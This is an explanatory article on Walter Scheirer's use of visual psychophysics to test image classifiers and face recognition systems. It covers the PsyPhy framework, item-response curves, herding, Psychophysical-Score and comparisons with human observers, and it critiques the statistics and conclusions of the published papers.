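# Walter Scheirer's visual psychophysics approach to evaluating machine perception

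## Scheirer's case for testing vision models as psychologists test people

Visual psychophysics measures how responses change as an experimenter varies a visual stimulus in controlled steps. Psychologists have long used it to find out how much blur, darkness or rotation human sight can tolerate. Walter Scheirer, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, wants engineers to use it to test computer vision models, which identify what a picture contains, and to compare the results with people's.

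Scheirer, who works on computer vision and biometrics (identifying people by their faces or other bodily traits), held research posts at Harvard before moving to Notre Dame in 2015, according to Welding in *Scheirer receives 2020 NSF Early Career Development Award*. Samuel Anthony, a frequent co-author, came from Harvard's psychology department and Perceptive Automata, the company Scheirer co-founded. David Cox worked with both of them on a 2014 study that used measurements of human vision to train a face detector. Brandon RichardWebster was Scheirer's doctoral student and the lead author of most of the papers on testing. In his 2021 thesis, *Visual Psychophysics for Computer Vision*, he argued that the method can help at every stage of building a vision system.

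### How psychophysics measures sight

*Informing Machine Perception With Psychophysics* (Dulay, Poltoratski et al., 2024), which Scheirer co-wrote, traces psychophysics to 1860, when Gustav Fechner set out how to measure a sensation against the stimulus that causes it. The experimenter controls a physical quantity, records the response, and works out the relation between the two. This doesn't require looking inside the subject's head, so the method can also be used on a program whose inner workings are hard to read.

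Suppose a volunteer glimpses a blurred letter, either E or F, and must press one of two keys to say which it was. Psychologists call this a two-alternative forced choice, or 2AFC. The experimenter runs 100 trials at each of five levels of blur. The volunteer gets 99 right at level 1, 96 at level 2, 84 at level 3, 61 at level 4 and 50 at level 5. A plot of those scores against the amount of blur (the stimulus level) is an item-response curve.

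The 50 at the end does not mean that the volunteer recognised half of the letters. Someone with closed eyes would score about the same. If a subject recognises the letter on a fraction $p$ of the trials and guesses blindly among $M$ options on the rest, the expected accuracy is

$$a = p + \frac{1-p}{M}.$$

With two options, guessing keeps accuracy from falling much below 50% however heavy the blur, so the 61% at level 4 corresponds to real recognition on only 22% of trials. The floor would be 25% with four letters to choose from, and it is 0.1% for a classifier that picks among 1,000 categories. Two curves with different floors can therefore look very different even when the underlying ability is the same.

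The perceptual threshold is the level at which the subject stops recognising the stimulus reliably. Experimenters commonly define "reliably" as accuracy halfway between guessing and perfection, which is 75% in a two-way task. If straight lines join the measured points, the volunteer's accuracy crosses 75% at about level 3.4. A 90% criterion would put the threshold at 2.5, so thresholds are comparable only under the same criterion.

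Researchers usually fit a smooth S-shaped curve through the points. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) still uses this technique, applying it to the answers of 19 people and eight image classifiers on 300 pictures that mix a duck with a rabbit. The vertical axis shows the share of "rabbit" answers, since an ambiguous picture has no correct answer.

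The forced choice also removes a bias. When people are asked whether they saw something, cautious people answer "no" more often than bold people with the same eyesight. In a forced choice, both have to pick which of two options matches.

### What a benchmark average hides

Computer vision researchers, by contrast, mostly judge models by their accuracy on labeled photographs. They collect a large set, often from the web, have people label it, train the model on one part and test it on another. The best-known benchmark of this kind is ImageNet, whose 2012 edition had 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. That year a neural network called AlexNet cut the top-5 error from 25.8% to 16.4%. Top-5 error is the share of images for which the right label is not among the model's five best guesses. Every entrant classified the same images, so the size of the improvement was clear.

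*PsyPhy* (RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer, 2016), which introduced the testing framework of the same name, argues that such a score doesn't show which conditions cause a model to fail. A web photograph captures one combination of light, distance, angle and focus, and nobody recorded those values. If a model misses a dog that is dim, half hidden and seen from behind, there is no way to tell from the photograph alone which of these conditions caused the error. Averaging over thousands of photographs makes the cause even harder to identify.

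Two invented models show how much an average can conceal. Each faces the same number of images at five levels of blur:

| Blur level | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (sharp) | 98% | 72% |
| 2 | 95% | 71% |
| 3 | 85% | 70% |
| 4 | 50% | 69% |
| 5 (heavy) | 22% | 68% |
| Average | 70% | 70% |

Model A is excellent until the picture degrades, when its performance collapses, while Model B is mediocre but hardly affected by blur. This difference would matter a great deal to an engineer choosing a camera system for fog, but the bottom row does not show it.

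The models' equal scores also depend on the mix of blur levels in the test set. A benchmark score is a weighted sum, $\sum_s w_s\,a(s)$, where $a(s)$ is the accuracy at blur level $s$ and $w_s$ is the share of images at that level. If 80% of the images are sharp and the other levels have 5% each, model A scores 91% and model B 71.5%. With web photographs, the weights depend on which images photographers happened to upload. An item-response curve gives $a(s)$ directly, and anyone who knows the conditions of use can then supply the weights.

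Richard Webster, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Psychophysics for Making Face Recognition Algorithms More Explainable*, recall that Apple's Face ID failed on stage at its launch in 2017. Observers suspected the dark hall and the harsh spotlight, but Apple blamed repeated attempts by other people to unlock the phone before the show. An overall error rate could not have shown which explanation was right, but a test that changed only the lighting would at least have shown whether lighting was a plausible cause.

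Scheirer objects to averages more than to photographs. The PsyPhy tests use computer-rendered scenes, but they also add known amounts of blur to web photographs, even though the original light and angle are unknown. A psychophysical curve shows the condition under which a model fails, but not what inside the model makes it fail. RichardWebster, Dulay and colleagues (2022) concede in *Psychophysical-Score* that psychophysical methods, including their own earlier ones, showed what an observer perceives but did little to explain why.

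PsyPhy describes datasets and psychophysics as compatible and does not call for abolishing benchmarks. A model that learns from data needs a great deal of it, varied enough to cover the many forms a chair or a dog can take. One could add that a large set of uncontrolled photographs will contain difficulties that psychophysical tests miss, because experimenters test only for the weaknesses they thought of.

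### The Chinese Room and claims of human-like vision

The PsyPhy paper opens with a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room. Messages in Chinese come under the door, and the person follows a computer program's instructions to write replies in Chinese. The replies seem to a reader outside to come from someone who understands Chinese, but the person inside still doesn't understand it.

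RichardWebster and colleagues apply the Chinese room argument to an image classifier. The test photographs are the messages, the labelled training data are the instructions, and the high benchmark score is the fluent reply. They ask whether the classifier has solved object recognition or only the dataset. They cite studies in which error rose when researchers trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another, as one would expect if some of its skill were specific to the first dataset. A good score therefore does not prove that a model sees as people do.

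Searle's own argument goes further than the paper needs, and partly works against it. In his original story, the replies are as good as a native speaker's, and he argues that even perfect behaviour doesn't prove understanding. Testing a network with blurred pictures also measures only behaviour. If the network's item-response curves matched human curves for every perturbation anyone could devise, Searle could still raise the same objection. Failing the test wouldn't settle whether the network understands either, since people also fail when the blur is heavy enough.

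A behavioural test can refute a claim about behaviour. The paper's opening question is how a good scientist might falsify the statement that an algorithm recognises objects with human-like ability. A single perturbation under which people succeed and the algorithm fails is enough. This use of psychophysics remains valid whether or not Searle was right about understanding.

In his public remarks, Scheirer treats human-like machine vision as a goal not yet reached. In the 2020 award announcement, he marvelled at the brain's ability to extract meaning from the senses in milliseconds and called how it adapts to its input "the secret we want to tap into". His laboratory's project list, University of Notre Dame's *Projects*, introduces the psychophysics work with a self-driving car that makes a lethal mistake, and urges thorough assessment before anyone completely trusts such systems.

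The papers he co-wrote are blunter. The 2022 article states that the dominant networks "continue to pale in comparison to biological vision". In 2024, Dulay and colleagues still called the human capacity superior, while noting that some networks cope better than people with certain kinds of noise. These claims are broader than the group's own measurements support, since the 2022 experiments covered twelve models, the newest from 2019.

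### Earlier and parallel work

Others had compared people with vision programs before PsyPhy, some using the same forced-choice tasks. In *The Individual is Nothing, the Class Everything*, Riesenhuber and Poggio (2000) showed volunteers a computer-rendered car, then two more in succession, and asked which matched the first. Software blended the cars from a few prototypes, so the experimenters could set exactly how similar the wrong answer was to the right one. Seven trained volunteers chose correctly on 84% to 89% of trials when the cars stayed at the angle used in training, and on 66% to 73% when the choice cars were rotated by 45 degrees. Riesenhuber and Poggio then compared these results with simulations from HMAX, their model of the brain's visual cortex. They noted that the forced-choice design "transfers to simulations in a straightforward way", a property PsyPhy also depends on. But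 their aim differed from PsyPhy's, since they wanted to explain human vision and used one model to do it.

Face recognition researchers had their own tradition of comparing people with machines. In *Face Recognition Algorithms Surpass Humans* (2007), O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues asked 49 students to judge whether two photographs taken in different lighting showed the same person, and gave seven algorithms the same 240 pairs. Three algorithms beat the students on difficult pairs and six beat them on easy ones. These results, published nearly a decade before PsyPhy, are a reason not to claim in general that people see better than machines. Richard Webster and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms had done better on good-quality still images, and people on video and more natural scenes.

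The 2007 study also marks the gap that Scheirer's group set out to fill. O'Toole and colleagues sorted the pairs into easy and difficult by the similarity scores of an older algorithm, not by a measured change in the light. They could establish who won, but not how far the lighting could shift before each algorithm broke down. (The PsyPhy authors also fault this line of work for not comparing models with one another, which seems a little hard on a study that plots seven algorithms on one graph.)

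More closely related work appeared around the same time as PsyPhy. PsyPhy cites a 2017 study by Robert Geirhos and colleagues that compared people and deep networks on degraded images, and another group's measurements of accuracy and reaction time in rapid categorisation. Engineers had already applied noise, blur and occlusion to photographs to find the weak points of face detectors.

PsyPhy's claim to novelty therefore rests on its method, not on the idea of testing machines like people. PsyPhy says that earlier work on altered images lacked a common starting point, the view of each object that a given model recognises most strongly. Every PsyPhy test begins from that preferred view, so any further change can only weaken the model's response or leave it unchanged. PsyPhy also turns the procedure into software that can run the same test on many models, over millions of images.

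## Running a PsyPhy test and reading its results on object recognition

PsyPhy, a Python package, finds the pictures that an image classifier recognises best, alters them by increasing amounts and counts the correct answers at each amount. RichardWebster and colleagues used it to study five neural networks, and Scheirer's group later adapted it to faces.

### Finding each network's preferred view

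The experimenter starts with candidate pictures for every class of object. RichardWebster and colleagues used both photographs and rendered scenes. They deliberately took the photographs from ImageNet's training set, which the networks had already learned from, to give each network the advantage of an expert. For the rendered scenes, a graphics program drew 40 three-dimensional objects, each belonging to an ImageNet class, alone in the centre of the picture. Four numbers define each scene: the object's size and its rotation about each of three axes.

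The software then searches the candidates for the network's preferred view of each class. A classifier's output is a list of probabilities, one per class. Let $V$ be that list for picture $i$, $c$ the correct class, and $c^*$ the class with the highest probability. The decision score is

$$D(i,c)=\begin{cases}V_{c^*} & \text{if } c^*=c\\ -V_{c^*} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A picture of an elephant scores 0.9 if the network's top answer is "elephant" with probability 0.9, and −0.6 if its top answer is "umbrella" with probability 0.6. The preferred view is the picture with the highest score. The search for the rendered objects covered 100,000 random combinations of rotation and size per object, or 4 million pictures in all.

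Suppose the test began instead with a chair seen from behind, which the network barely recognises. Turning the chair would bring the seat and legs into view, so the response might improve before it got worse. The curve would then combine the effect of rotation with the effect of a poor starting view. Human experiments avoid this by starting near the canonical view, the angle from which people most readily recognise an object. A network's best angle may be different, so the software has to search for it.

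Strictly, the rule that no perturbation can strengthen the response holds only for pictures included in the search. The 100,000 random views are spread over four parameters, so they are about as dense as a grid with 18 values for each, or one every 20 degrees of rotation, and a slightly better view may lie in between. RichardWebster and colleagues do call the rendered view an approximation. The search among photographs didn't include sharpened or brightened copies either. But once a score is close to 1, it can't rise much.

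Because each network starts with the images it recognises best, different networks may be tested on different images, which may explain some of the difference between their curves. The curves also show best-case performance. A network that can still recognise a dog when its best dog photograph is moderately blurred may fail when an ordinary one is blurred by the same amount.

### Altering the pictures and scoring the answers

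PsyPhy uses stimulus levels fixed in advance, whereas psychologists often save time by choosing the next level according to the volunteer's last answer. PsyPhy's levels are log-spaced, meaning each is a constant multiple of the one before, as in 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. This spacing puts most of the measurements near the preferred view, where small changes in performance are easiest to miss.

The study altered photographs with blur, partial covering, salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels), and changes in brightness, contrast and sharpness. The last three can go up or down, which makes nine conditions. Each condition had 200 levels plus the unaltered picture, or 201 pictures per class for each network. Across 1,000 classes and five networks, that came to about a million photographs per condition and about 9 million in total. The rendered objects, which added about 683,000 pictures,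 went through the same changes, and the graphics program also rotated and resized them.

For M-alternative forced choice (MAFC), in which a classifier chooses among all the classes it has learned, the software uses the decision score above. A positive score counts as correct and a negative score as wrong. The classifier's confidence doesn't otherwise affect the result, so a network whose probability for "elephant" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 is still marked correct as long as no other class has a higher probability.

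The 2AFC version ignores class names. It gives the network three pictures: the altered picture $i$, the unaltered preferred view $p$ of the same object, and the preferred view $q$ of another object chosen at random. For each one the software records the activations of the network's final feature layer, a list of numbers $W$ that describes the picture before the network attaches a label. It then computes the Pearson correlation $r$, which is 1 when two lists rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when they show no such relation. The answer is correct if

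$$r(W_i,W_p) > r(W_i,W_q).$$

If an altered teapot correlates at 0.62 with the original teapot and at 0.48 with a chair, the network has passed the trial. (The published pseudocode goes wrong when both correlations are negative, because it then counts right answers as wrong and wrong ones as right.)

A network can pass the 2AFC test without being able to name the object. It only has to match the altered teapot more closely to its own original than to something else, whereas MAFC requires the right name out of 1,000. If the image is unaltered, the network is practically certain to pass 2AFC, since the picture's correlation with itself is 1.

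### From single trials to a curve

Each class supplies one trial per level. Accuracy at a level is the number of correct answers divided by the number of classes, which gives one point on the item-response curve. If a network gets 24 of the 40 rendered objects right in 2AFC, the point is at 60%. Guessing would give 50%, so by the guessing formula the network matched only 20% of the objects without guessing.

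Even that is uncertain, because 40 trials are few. The usual 95% margin for an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ trials is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}},$$

which comes to about 15 points here. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 75%, a range that includes pure guessing. With 1,000 classes of photographs the margin shrinks to about 3 points. Small differences between networks therefore mean much more on the photographs than on the rendered objects.

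RichardWebster and colleagues smoothed the curve by averaging over a sliding window of 15 levels, rather than fitting an S-shaped function to the points. This makes the plot easier to read, but it reduces the uncertainty less than testing 15 times as many objects would, because neighbouring levels show the same 40 objects. Smoothing also makes a sudden collapse look more gradual than it was.

To compare perturbations on one chart, they reduced each curve to the area under it, divided by the largest area possible:

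$$A=\frac{1}{b_u-b_l}\int_{b_l}^{b_u}a(s)\,ds.$$

Here $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lowest and highest stimulus levels, and a perfect network scores 1. The software approximates the integral by adding up the areas of narrow rectangles.

The choice of $b_u$ can change the result a great deal. A network that is perfect up to blur level 2 and at 50% beyond it has an area of $(2\times1+2\times0.5)/4=0.75$ if the test stops at level 4, but $(2\times1+8\times0.5)/10=0.60$ if the test goes on to level 10, even though it fails at the same point. RichardWebster and colleagues warn about this for perturbations with no natural maximum, such as blur. The problem is smaller for rotation, which has natural limits because an object can only make one full turn before the views repeat. But a reader still can't tell from the bars for blur and rotation which of them the network handles better, unless the experimenter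 has some reason to treat the two ranges as equally severe.

### What made the networks fail

The five networks were AlexNet, CaffeNet, GoogleNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. All are convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small learned filters, and were trained on ImageNet 2012. In 2AFC, their accuracy stayed high under rotation and changes in contrast and sharpness, but fell below 80% under other perturbations.

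Blur was among the changes that hurt recognition most. Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, had already found that blur hurt four networks tested on 10,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the weakness doesn't depend on starting from preferred views. RichardWebster and colleagues concluded that the networks' receptive fields were too small. A receptive field is the part of the picture that feeds one unit of the network. Its size is set by the network's design and doesn't change during training.

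An earlier experiment counts against that explanation. In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) blurred ImageNet photographs and found that VGG-16's top-5 accuracy fell from 90.9% to 61.0% under strong defocus. After they gave the network three more rounds of training on a mixture of sharp and blurred pictures, its accuracy under the same blur rose to 87.0%, and it stayed at 90.6% on sharp pictures. Since the receptive fields had not changed, their size can't account for most of the loss, which came mainly from a lack of training on blurred pictures. A version trained further on strongly blurred pictures alone reached 88.4% on those but only 16.1% on sharp ones, so including both kinds was important.

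When rendered objects were shrunk to 20% of their original size, every network scored about 60% or lower in 2AFC. This failure is harder to excuse because the objects' structure was still plain to see. With 40 objects, a score of 60% is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing. If "size" means width, a shrunken object covers 4% of its former area, and the network may be responding mostly to the background.

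Rotation seemed to do little harm in 2AFC, but in MAFC accuracy fell below about 20% at some angles. The lower chance accuracy in MAFC explains only part of this difference. Even 80% accuracy in 2AFC would mean real matches on 60% of trials after correcting for guessing, well above the networks' accuracy when they had to name the object. Apparently a rotated object still resembled its original more than it resembled an unrelated object, but not enough for the networks to label it correctly.

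In MAFC, the networks' accuracy dropped quickly as contrast rose, but held fairly steady as contrast fell, until the objects were very faint. This may be because a strong increase turns many pixels pure black or white and destroys the detail between them, whereas a moderate decrease weakens the detail but mostly preserves it. RichardWebster and colleagues noted that people with poor contrast sensitivity may struggle to drive at night, but said that self-driving systems built on such networks "can be expected to operate more effectively in the dark".

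A network that tolerates low contrast in these tests won't necessarily recognize objects in the dark. The low-contrast pictures were well-exposed photographs that software altered pixel by pixel. A camera on a dark road collects too little light, so random noise is large compared with the scene, and a longer exposure blurs anything that moves. Dodge and Karam found that noise and blur harmed networks most, while lowered contrast did much less harm.

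Evidence from real roads isn't encouraging either. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (2022), in *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark*, found that cars with automatic braking for pedestrians had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but that the systems made no difference at night on roads without streetlights. Scimex's *Self-driving cars are better drivers than we are, mostly*, a news item on a study in *Nature Communications*, reports that self-driving vehicles were generally safer than human drivers but more prone to accidents at dawn and dusk. Both comparisons involve whole vehicles and can't isolate the recognition software, but neither supports the idea that such systems do well in the dark.

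### Random variation, training data and architecture

RichardWebster and colleagues also checked whether the curves depended on the exact state of a network. They repeated the MAFC tests on AlexNet, using dropout to switch off a random half of the units in two of its late layers. They ran five repeats for each perturbation except noise and partial covering, which are already random. Most of the five curves had much the same shape, so the failures did not come from a few odd units.

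The runs agreed less closely in detail. In over half the cases, the largest gap between two runs was more than 10 points. The widest was 16.5 points, or between six and seven objects out of 40, for sharpness on the rendered objects. The check covered one network and did not involve retraining it, so it is unknown how much the curves would change between training runs.

The 2AFC curves of all five networks followed the same trends. RichardWebster and colleagues took this to mean that training data influences a model's behaviour more than its architecture does. But all five networks were trained on the same data, so the experiment couldn't measure the data's effect. At most, the result suggests that these differences in architecture mattered little. Some of them were slight, since CaffeNet is AlexNet with two operations in the opposite order, and VGG-19 is VGG-16 with three more layers.

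Dodge and Karam did find differences between architectures trained on the same data. VGG-16 was the most resilient of their four networks under every distortion, and under noise the accuracy of VGG-16 and GoogLeNet fell more slowly than that of the two shallower networks.

Isolating the effect of training data requires keeping the architecture fixed. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained copies of ResNet-50 on differently distorted images. Networks trained on one kind of distortion far outperformed people on it. However, a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed close to chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, although the two look much alike to people. Even a network trained on eight other kinds of image got only 11% to 14% right on the kind of noise left out of its training, while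 a network trained specifically on that noise got over 70%.

Training data does matter a great deal, as the PsyPhy paper supposed, though its own experiment couldn't show it. Whether it matters more than architecture depends on which datasets and architectures one compares. Architecture still matters. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that transformers, a later type of network, were generally more robust than convolutional networks trained on the same data.

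### The comparison with people

Twenty-four volunteers (21 for contrast) did shortened versions of both tasks. They saw each sample picture for 50 milliseconds and had unlimited time to answer. To avoid tiring them, the experimenters gave each person five trials per condition, all at one stimulus level. In the MAFC version, they chose among three options instead of 1,000. The pictures came from VGG-16's preferred views, so the volunteers saw images selected to suit a network.

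People performed consistently with the networks in only two of eleven experiments, one on rotation and one on raised brightness. They did better than the networks in most of the others, but worse in one on lowered contrast and a second on raised brightness. In that brightness experiment, they scored about 9% below VGG-19. With 120 human answers per condition, the margin of error would be around 7 points at an accuracy of 80%, so the brightness gap is uncertain.

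The three-option task raises people's scores relative to a network's. Someone who recognises 40% of the pictures and guesses the rest scores about 60% with three options, while a network that recognises 40% among 1,000 classes scores about 40%. A short list of options also makes a blurry shape easier to identify, and the guessing formula can't correct for that. These advantages make it more striking when people score lower than a network, as they did with lowered contrast.

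A single level is enough to show that a network fails on pictures that people recognise. It can't show how people's accuracy changes as the picture gets worse, or where their threshold lies. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, measured fuller curves. They gave people and networks the same 16 categories, showed each picture to people for 200 milliseconds, and tested eight levels of uniform noise with 800 human trials at each. Two of those levels are enough to show the danger of relying on one:

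| | No noise | Noise width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| GoogleNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |

VGG-16 did better than people on the clean pictures but far worse on the noisy ones, so an experimenter who tested only one kind would have missed that the ranking changed.

The same study found more mixed results than PsyPhy on lowered contrast. As contrast fell, AlexNet and GoogleNet lost accuracy faster than people did, while VGG-16 lost it at about the same rate. At 1% contrast, people were right about 6% of the time, no better than guessing, but VGG-16 was right 17.5% of the time. In their 2018 experiments, Geirhos and colleagues found people slightly more robust to low contrast than GoogleNet, VGG-19 and the newer ResNet-152. PsyPhy's volunteers may have done worse than the networks because the one contrast level they were tested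 on was very faint, or because they had only 50 milliseconds to look.

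## Face recognition, likeness to human vision and newer models

An object classifier picks from a fixed list of classes, but a face recognition system compares a new picture with a gallery of enrolled people. It gives each comparison a similarity score and reports a match only if the score passes a threshold. When Richard Webster and colleagues adapted PsyPhy to faces in 2018, they replaced its first step, the search for a preferred view, with one called herding.

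### Herding the sheep

The name comes from biometrics, where researchers sort people into a "menagerie". Sheep match themselves and nobody else. Goats are hard to match, lambs are easy to impersonate, and wolves are good at impersonating others. If a system already confuses two people in clean pictures, researchers can learn little about the effect of blur from its mistakes on blurred pictures of them. The software therefore removes everyone except the sheep.

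It compares every face with itself and with all the others, then tries out a threshold. A face that fails to match itself counts as an error, and so does a match between two different people. The software deletes the face involved in the most errors and repeats this until no errors remain. If it has removed $r$ faces at threshold $t$, the loss is

$$r + (1 - 0.99999\,t).$$

An optimiser makes 250 attempts to find the threshold with the lowest loss. Thresholds run from 0 to 1, so losing even one face increases the loss by more than any rise in the threshold can reduce it. The best threshold is therefore the highest of those that keep the most faces.

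The experimenters then altered the remaining faces by increasing amounts and compared them with the unaltered gallery. In the published pseudocode, the match rate at each level of alteration is the share of altered faces whose similarity to their own original still passes the threshold.

They tested five systems on 1,000 photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a benchmark on which the best systems already had almost no room to improve. They altered the photographs in the same ways as in the object study and added three more kinds of noise, again using 200 levels of each alteration. They also rendered 220 artificial faces, kept 206 for each system, and changed the faces' expressions in 50 steps.

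### A blink and a benchmark score

VGG-Face, a deep network, withstood the changes best. OpenBR, an older system that describes faces with hand-designed measures of texture and local edges, usually trails deep networks on benchmarks, but it surprisingly beat several of them in most of these experiments. It had a small advantage because it was the only system that lost any of the 1,000 photographs in herding, so its test left out the faces that were hardest for it.

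As the rendered eyelids closed, the match rates of three of the five systems (OpenBR, FaceNet and OpenFace) fell sharply. VGG-Face and a simple three-layer network still performed well.

FaceNet and OpenFace were both supposed to be implementations of the same Google algorithm. FaceNet's reported accuracy on LFW was 0.992, against 0.9292 for OpenFace, yet in the psychophysical tests FaceNet failed much earlier. This prompted Richard Webster and colleagues to look at the code and training data, where they found three differences:

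- OpenFace's developers trained it on about 500,000 images from two collections. FaceNet's developers used part of a third collection, after discarding pictures in which their software couldn't locate the facial landmarks. That removed many partly covered faces and silhouettes.
- OpenFace kept the network design that Google had described, while FaceNet used a newer one.
- The two used different programs to find and align faces.

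Richard Webster and colleagues thought the filtered training data was the most likely cause, since a network can't learn to tolerate conditions missing from its training data. This is plausible, but they didn't retrain either network to check, and because the networks differed in three ways, the curves can't show which difference mattered. The test was mainly useful here for prompting a search for the cause.

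### Could the threshold explain the gaps?

The herding rule is another possible explanation. The text of the 2018 paper describes splitting the faces into two sets, but the pseudocode puts the same pictures on both sides of the comparison. The results fit the pseudocode better. OpenFace kept all 1,000 faces, which would be unlikely if herding had required it to match different photographs of the same person, because it gets about 7% of LFW's pairs wrong.

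A picture compared with itself has a similarity of 1, so raising the threshold during herding removes false matches and never loses a true one. The rule also favours high thresholds for their own sake, so the search moves towards 1, a far stricter standard than anyone would use to match two photographs taken on different days.

Suppose a system gives strangers scores of at most 0.6, and herding sets its threshold at 0.99. A slight blur lowers a face's similarity to its original from 1 to 0.95. This counts as a failure, even though the right person is still by far the best match in the gallery. A second system, whose scores fall in a narrower range, might give the same blurred face 0.995 and pass. The curves would then differ because the systems scale their scores differently, even if both always identified the right person.

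FaceNet's benchmark result makes this worry more serious. It judged 99.2% of LFW pairs correctly with a threshold suited to that task, even though the two photographs in a pair can differ in expression, lighting and pose. It would be surprising if such a network failed to recognise people because they blinked. Some of the gap may still be real, and VGG-Face's steady performance shows that a strict rule need not make every system fail at once. To separate the two explanations, one could repeat the test with thresholds that give each system the same false-match rate on a separate set of photographs, or count how often the right person ranks first.

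The comparison with people was small. Fourteen participants each did three trials per condition, giving 42 answers per condition and a margin of error of about 12 points at 80% accuracy. They saw a face for 50 milliseconds (200 for rendered faces), then chose the most similar of three. They had no threshold to pass, and the experimenters picked the sets of faces to keep people from scoring perfectly. People did well on the photographs and struggled with the rendered faces, which resembled one another more closely. The curves for blur and falling contrast are only weak evidence that people and algorithms behaved alike.

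*The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Notre Dame and other universities in which Scheirer had no part, compared human and algorithmic judgements of how similar faces are. It drew on far more people, with 4,000 participants and 329 standardised photographs, according to *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* from Notre Dame's Lucy Family Institute. People and algorithms usually agreed, and people with a talent for recognising faces matched the algorithms' judgements at least 15% more often. Ahmed Abbasi, one of the researchers, said that "top-tier AI is now as good as the best human experts". But the researchers didn't degrade the photographs step by step, so their study can't show whether current systems still have the weaknesses found in 2018.

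### Psychophysical-Score

A model might tolerate as much blur as people do and still judge likeness quite differently. In their 2022 article, RichardWebster and colleagues tried to measure how closely a model's judgments of likeness match people's with a single number called Psychophysical-Score.

They began with three-dimensional models of objects from 55 classes. They rendered two objects, say a chair and a lamp, converted the pictures to greyscale, blurred them and blended them into a series of seven. The first picture is all chair, and each later one contains one-sixth more lamp, so the last is all lamp. They chose objects whose outlines overlapped well, because otherwise one object would fade out as the other faded in.

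People saw two pairs of pictures from such a sequence and chose the pair that looked more alike. A statistical method called maximum-likelihood difference scaling then placed the seven pictures on a perceptual scale, from $\psi_0=0$ for the first to $\psi_6=1$ for the last. It picks the positions whose gaps best account for all the answers. If people consistently find the first two pictures less alike than the last two, the first two end up further apart on the scale.

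The next step reduces each scale to its skewness. If $m$ is the average of the five numbers between the fixed ends, the article's equation simplifies to

$$S = 1 - 2m.$$

For evenly spaced numbers $m$ is 0.5 and the skewness is 0. Take instead the scale 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1, on which the picture seems to change quickly at first and slowly later. Now $m$ is 0.64, so the skewness is $1-2\times0.64=-0.28$. (The article's text has the sign the other way round, with larger numbers giving positive skewness. This doesn't affect the final score if people and models get the same formula, because reversing both rankings leaves the correlation between them unchanged.)

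Psychophysical-Score is the rank correlation between human and model skewness across 1,450 pairs of classes. It is high if the pairs that are most lopsided for people are also the most lopsided, in the same direction, for the model.

Skewness does not measure how abruptly the change happens. On the scale 0, 0.02, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.98, 1, the object looks like a chair until the middle of the sequence, then abruptly becomes a lamp. The average $m$ is again 0.5, so this scale has the same skewness as even change. A model with a sharp boundary between objects and one with no boundary could therefore have the same skewness.

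The human data came from 2,390 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who gave about 2.7 million answers. That is roughly 1,900 answers per pair of classes, far more than in the earlier PsyPhy experiments. Because the method pools everyone's answers, each scale describes the group, not any individual.

RichardWebster and colleagues gave the same task to twelve models, seven ordinary convolutional networks and five with some inspiration from biology. They first removed the models' later layers to study low-level vision. For each model, the software then chose the pair of pictures whose activations inside the model were closer together.

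The variance of human skewness was 0.0615, about twice the 0.0305 that random answers produced. It was 0.0270 for Gabor filters, which detect stripes and edges and need no training. It was at most 0.0062 for the other models, and 0.0025 for CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system. People found some sequences much more lopsided than others, while most models treated nearly all of them as even.

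RichardWebster and colleagues attribute this to training that gives every class equal importance. The way the images are blended suggests a simpler cause. If a model's activations changed in proportion to the pixels, equal steps of blending would change the activations by equal amounts, and every sequence would have a skewness of 0. Early layers apply fewer nonlinear operations than a complete network, so removing the later layers may have helped to produce the low variance. The Gabor result shows that this can't be the whole explanation, since even simple filters can give scattered values.

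### The comparison with Brain-Score

Brain-Score measures how closely a model's internal activity matches recordings from monkeys' brains. RichardWebster and colleagues report that models with a high Psychophysical-Score also have a high Brain-Score. They suggest that a cheap online experiment could predict a model's score on the costly neural measure.

The evidence for this is weak. The comparison could include at most twelve models, and some had no published Brain-Score. Even with all twelve, a rank correlation would need to reach about 0.6 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. The two scores also come from slightly different models, because the Brain-Scores are for the published networks and the Psychophysical-Scores are for versions without their later layers.

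A bigger problem is that the comparison uses absolute correlations, which treat −0.3 and 0.3 as equally human-like. The article justifies this by the symmetry of the scales, since a sequence from chair to lamp could equally well run from lamp to chair. But reversing a sequence flips the skewness for both people and the model, so the sign of their correlation stays the same. A negative correlation means that the model's skewness runs opposite to people's, which does not suggest similar perception. The graph of the signed scores is U-shaped, so the apparent agreement with Brain-Score depends partly on the use of absolute values.

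ResNet-18 still didn't fit the pattern. RichardWebster and colleagues suggest that truncating it removed its skip connections, the shortcuts that carry information past intermediate layers. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and truncation could have distorted the other scores too. PredNet, another biologically inspired network, had a Psychophysical-Score near zero and a low Brain-Score. CORnet-S scored high on both measures, but its developers had used Brain-Score in designing it. Its Psychophysical-Score also didn't differ significantly from that of AlexNet, a plain network from 2012.

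### Blur and noise after web-scale training

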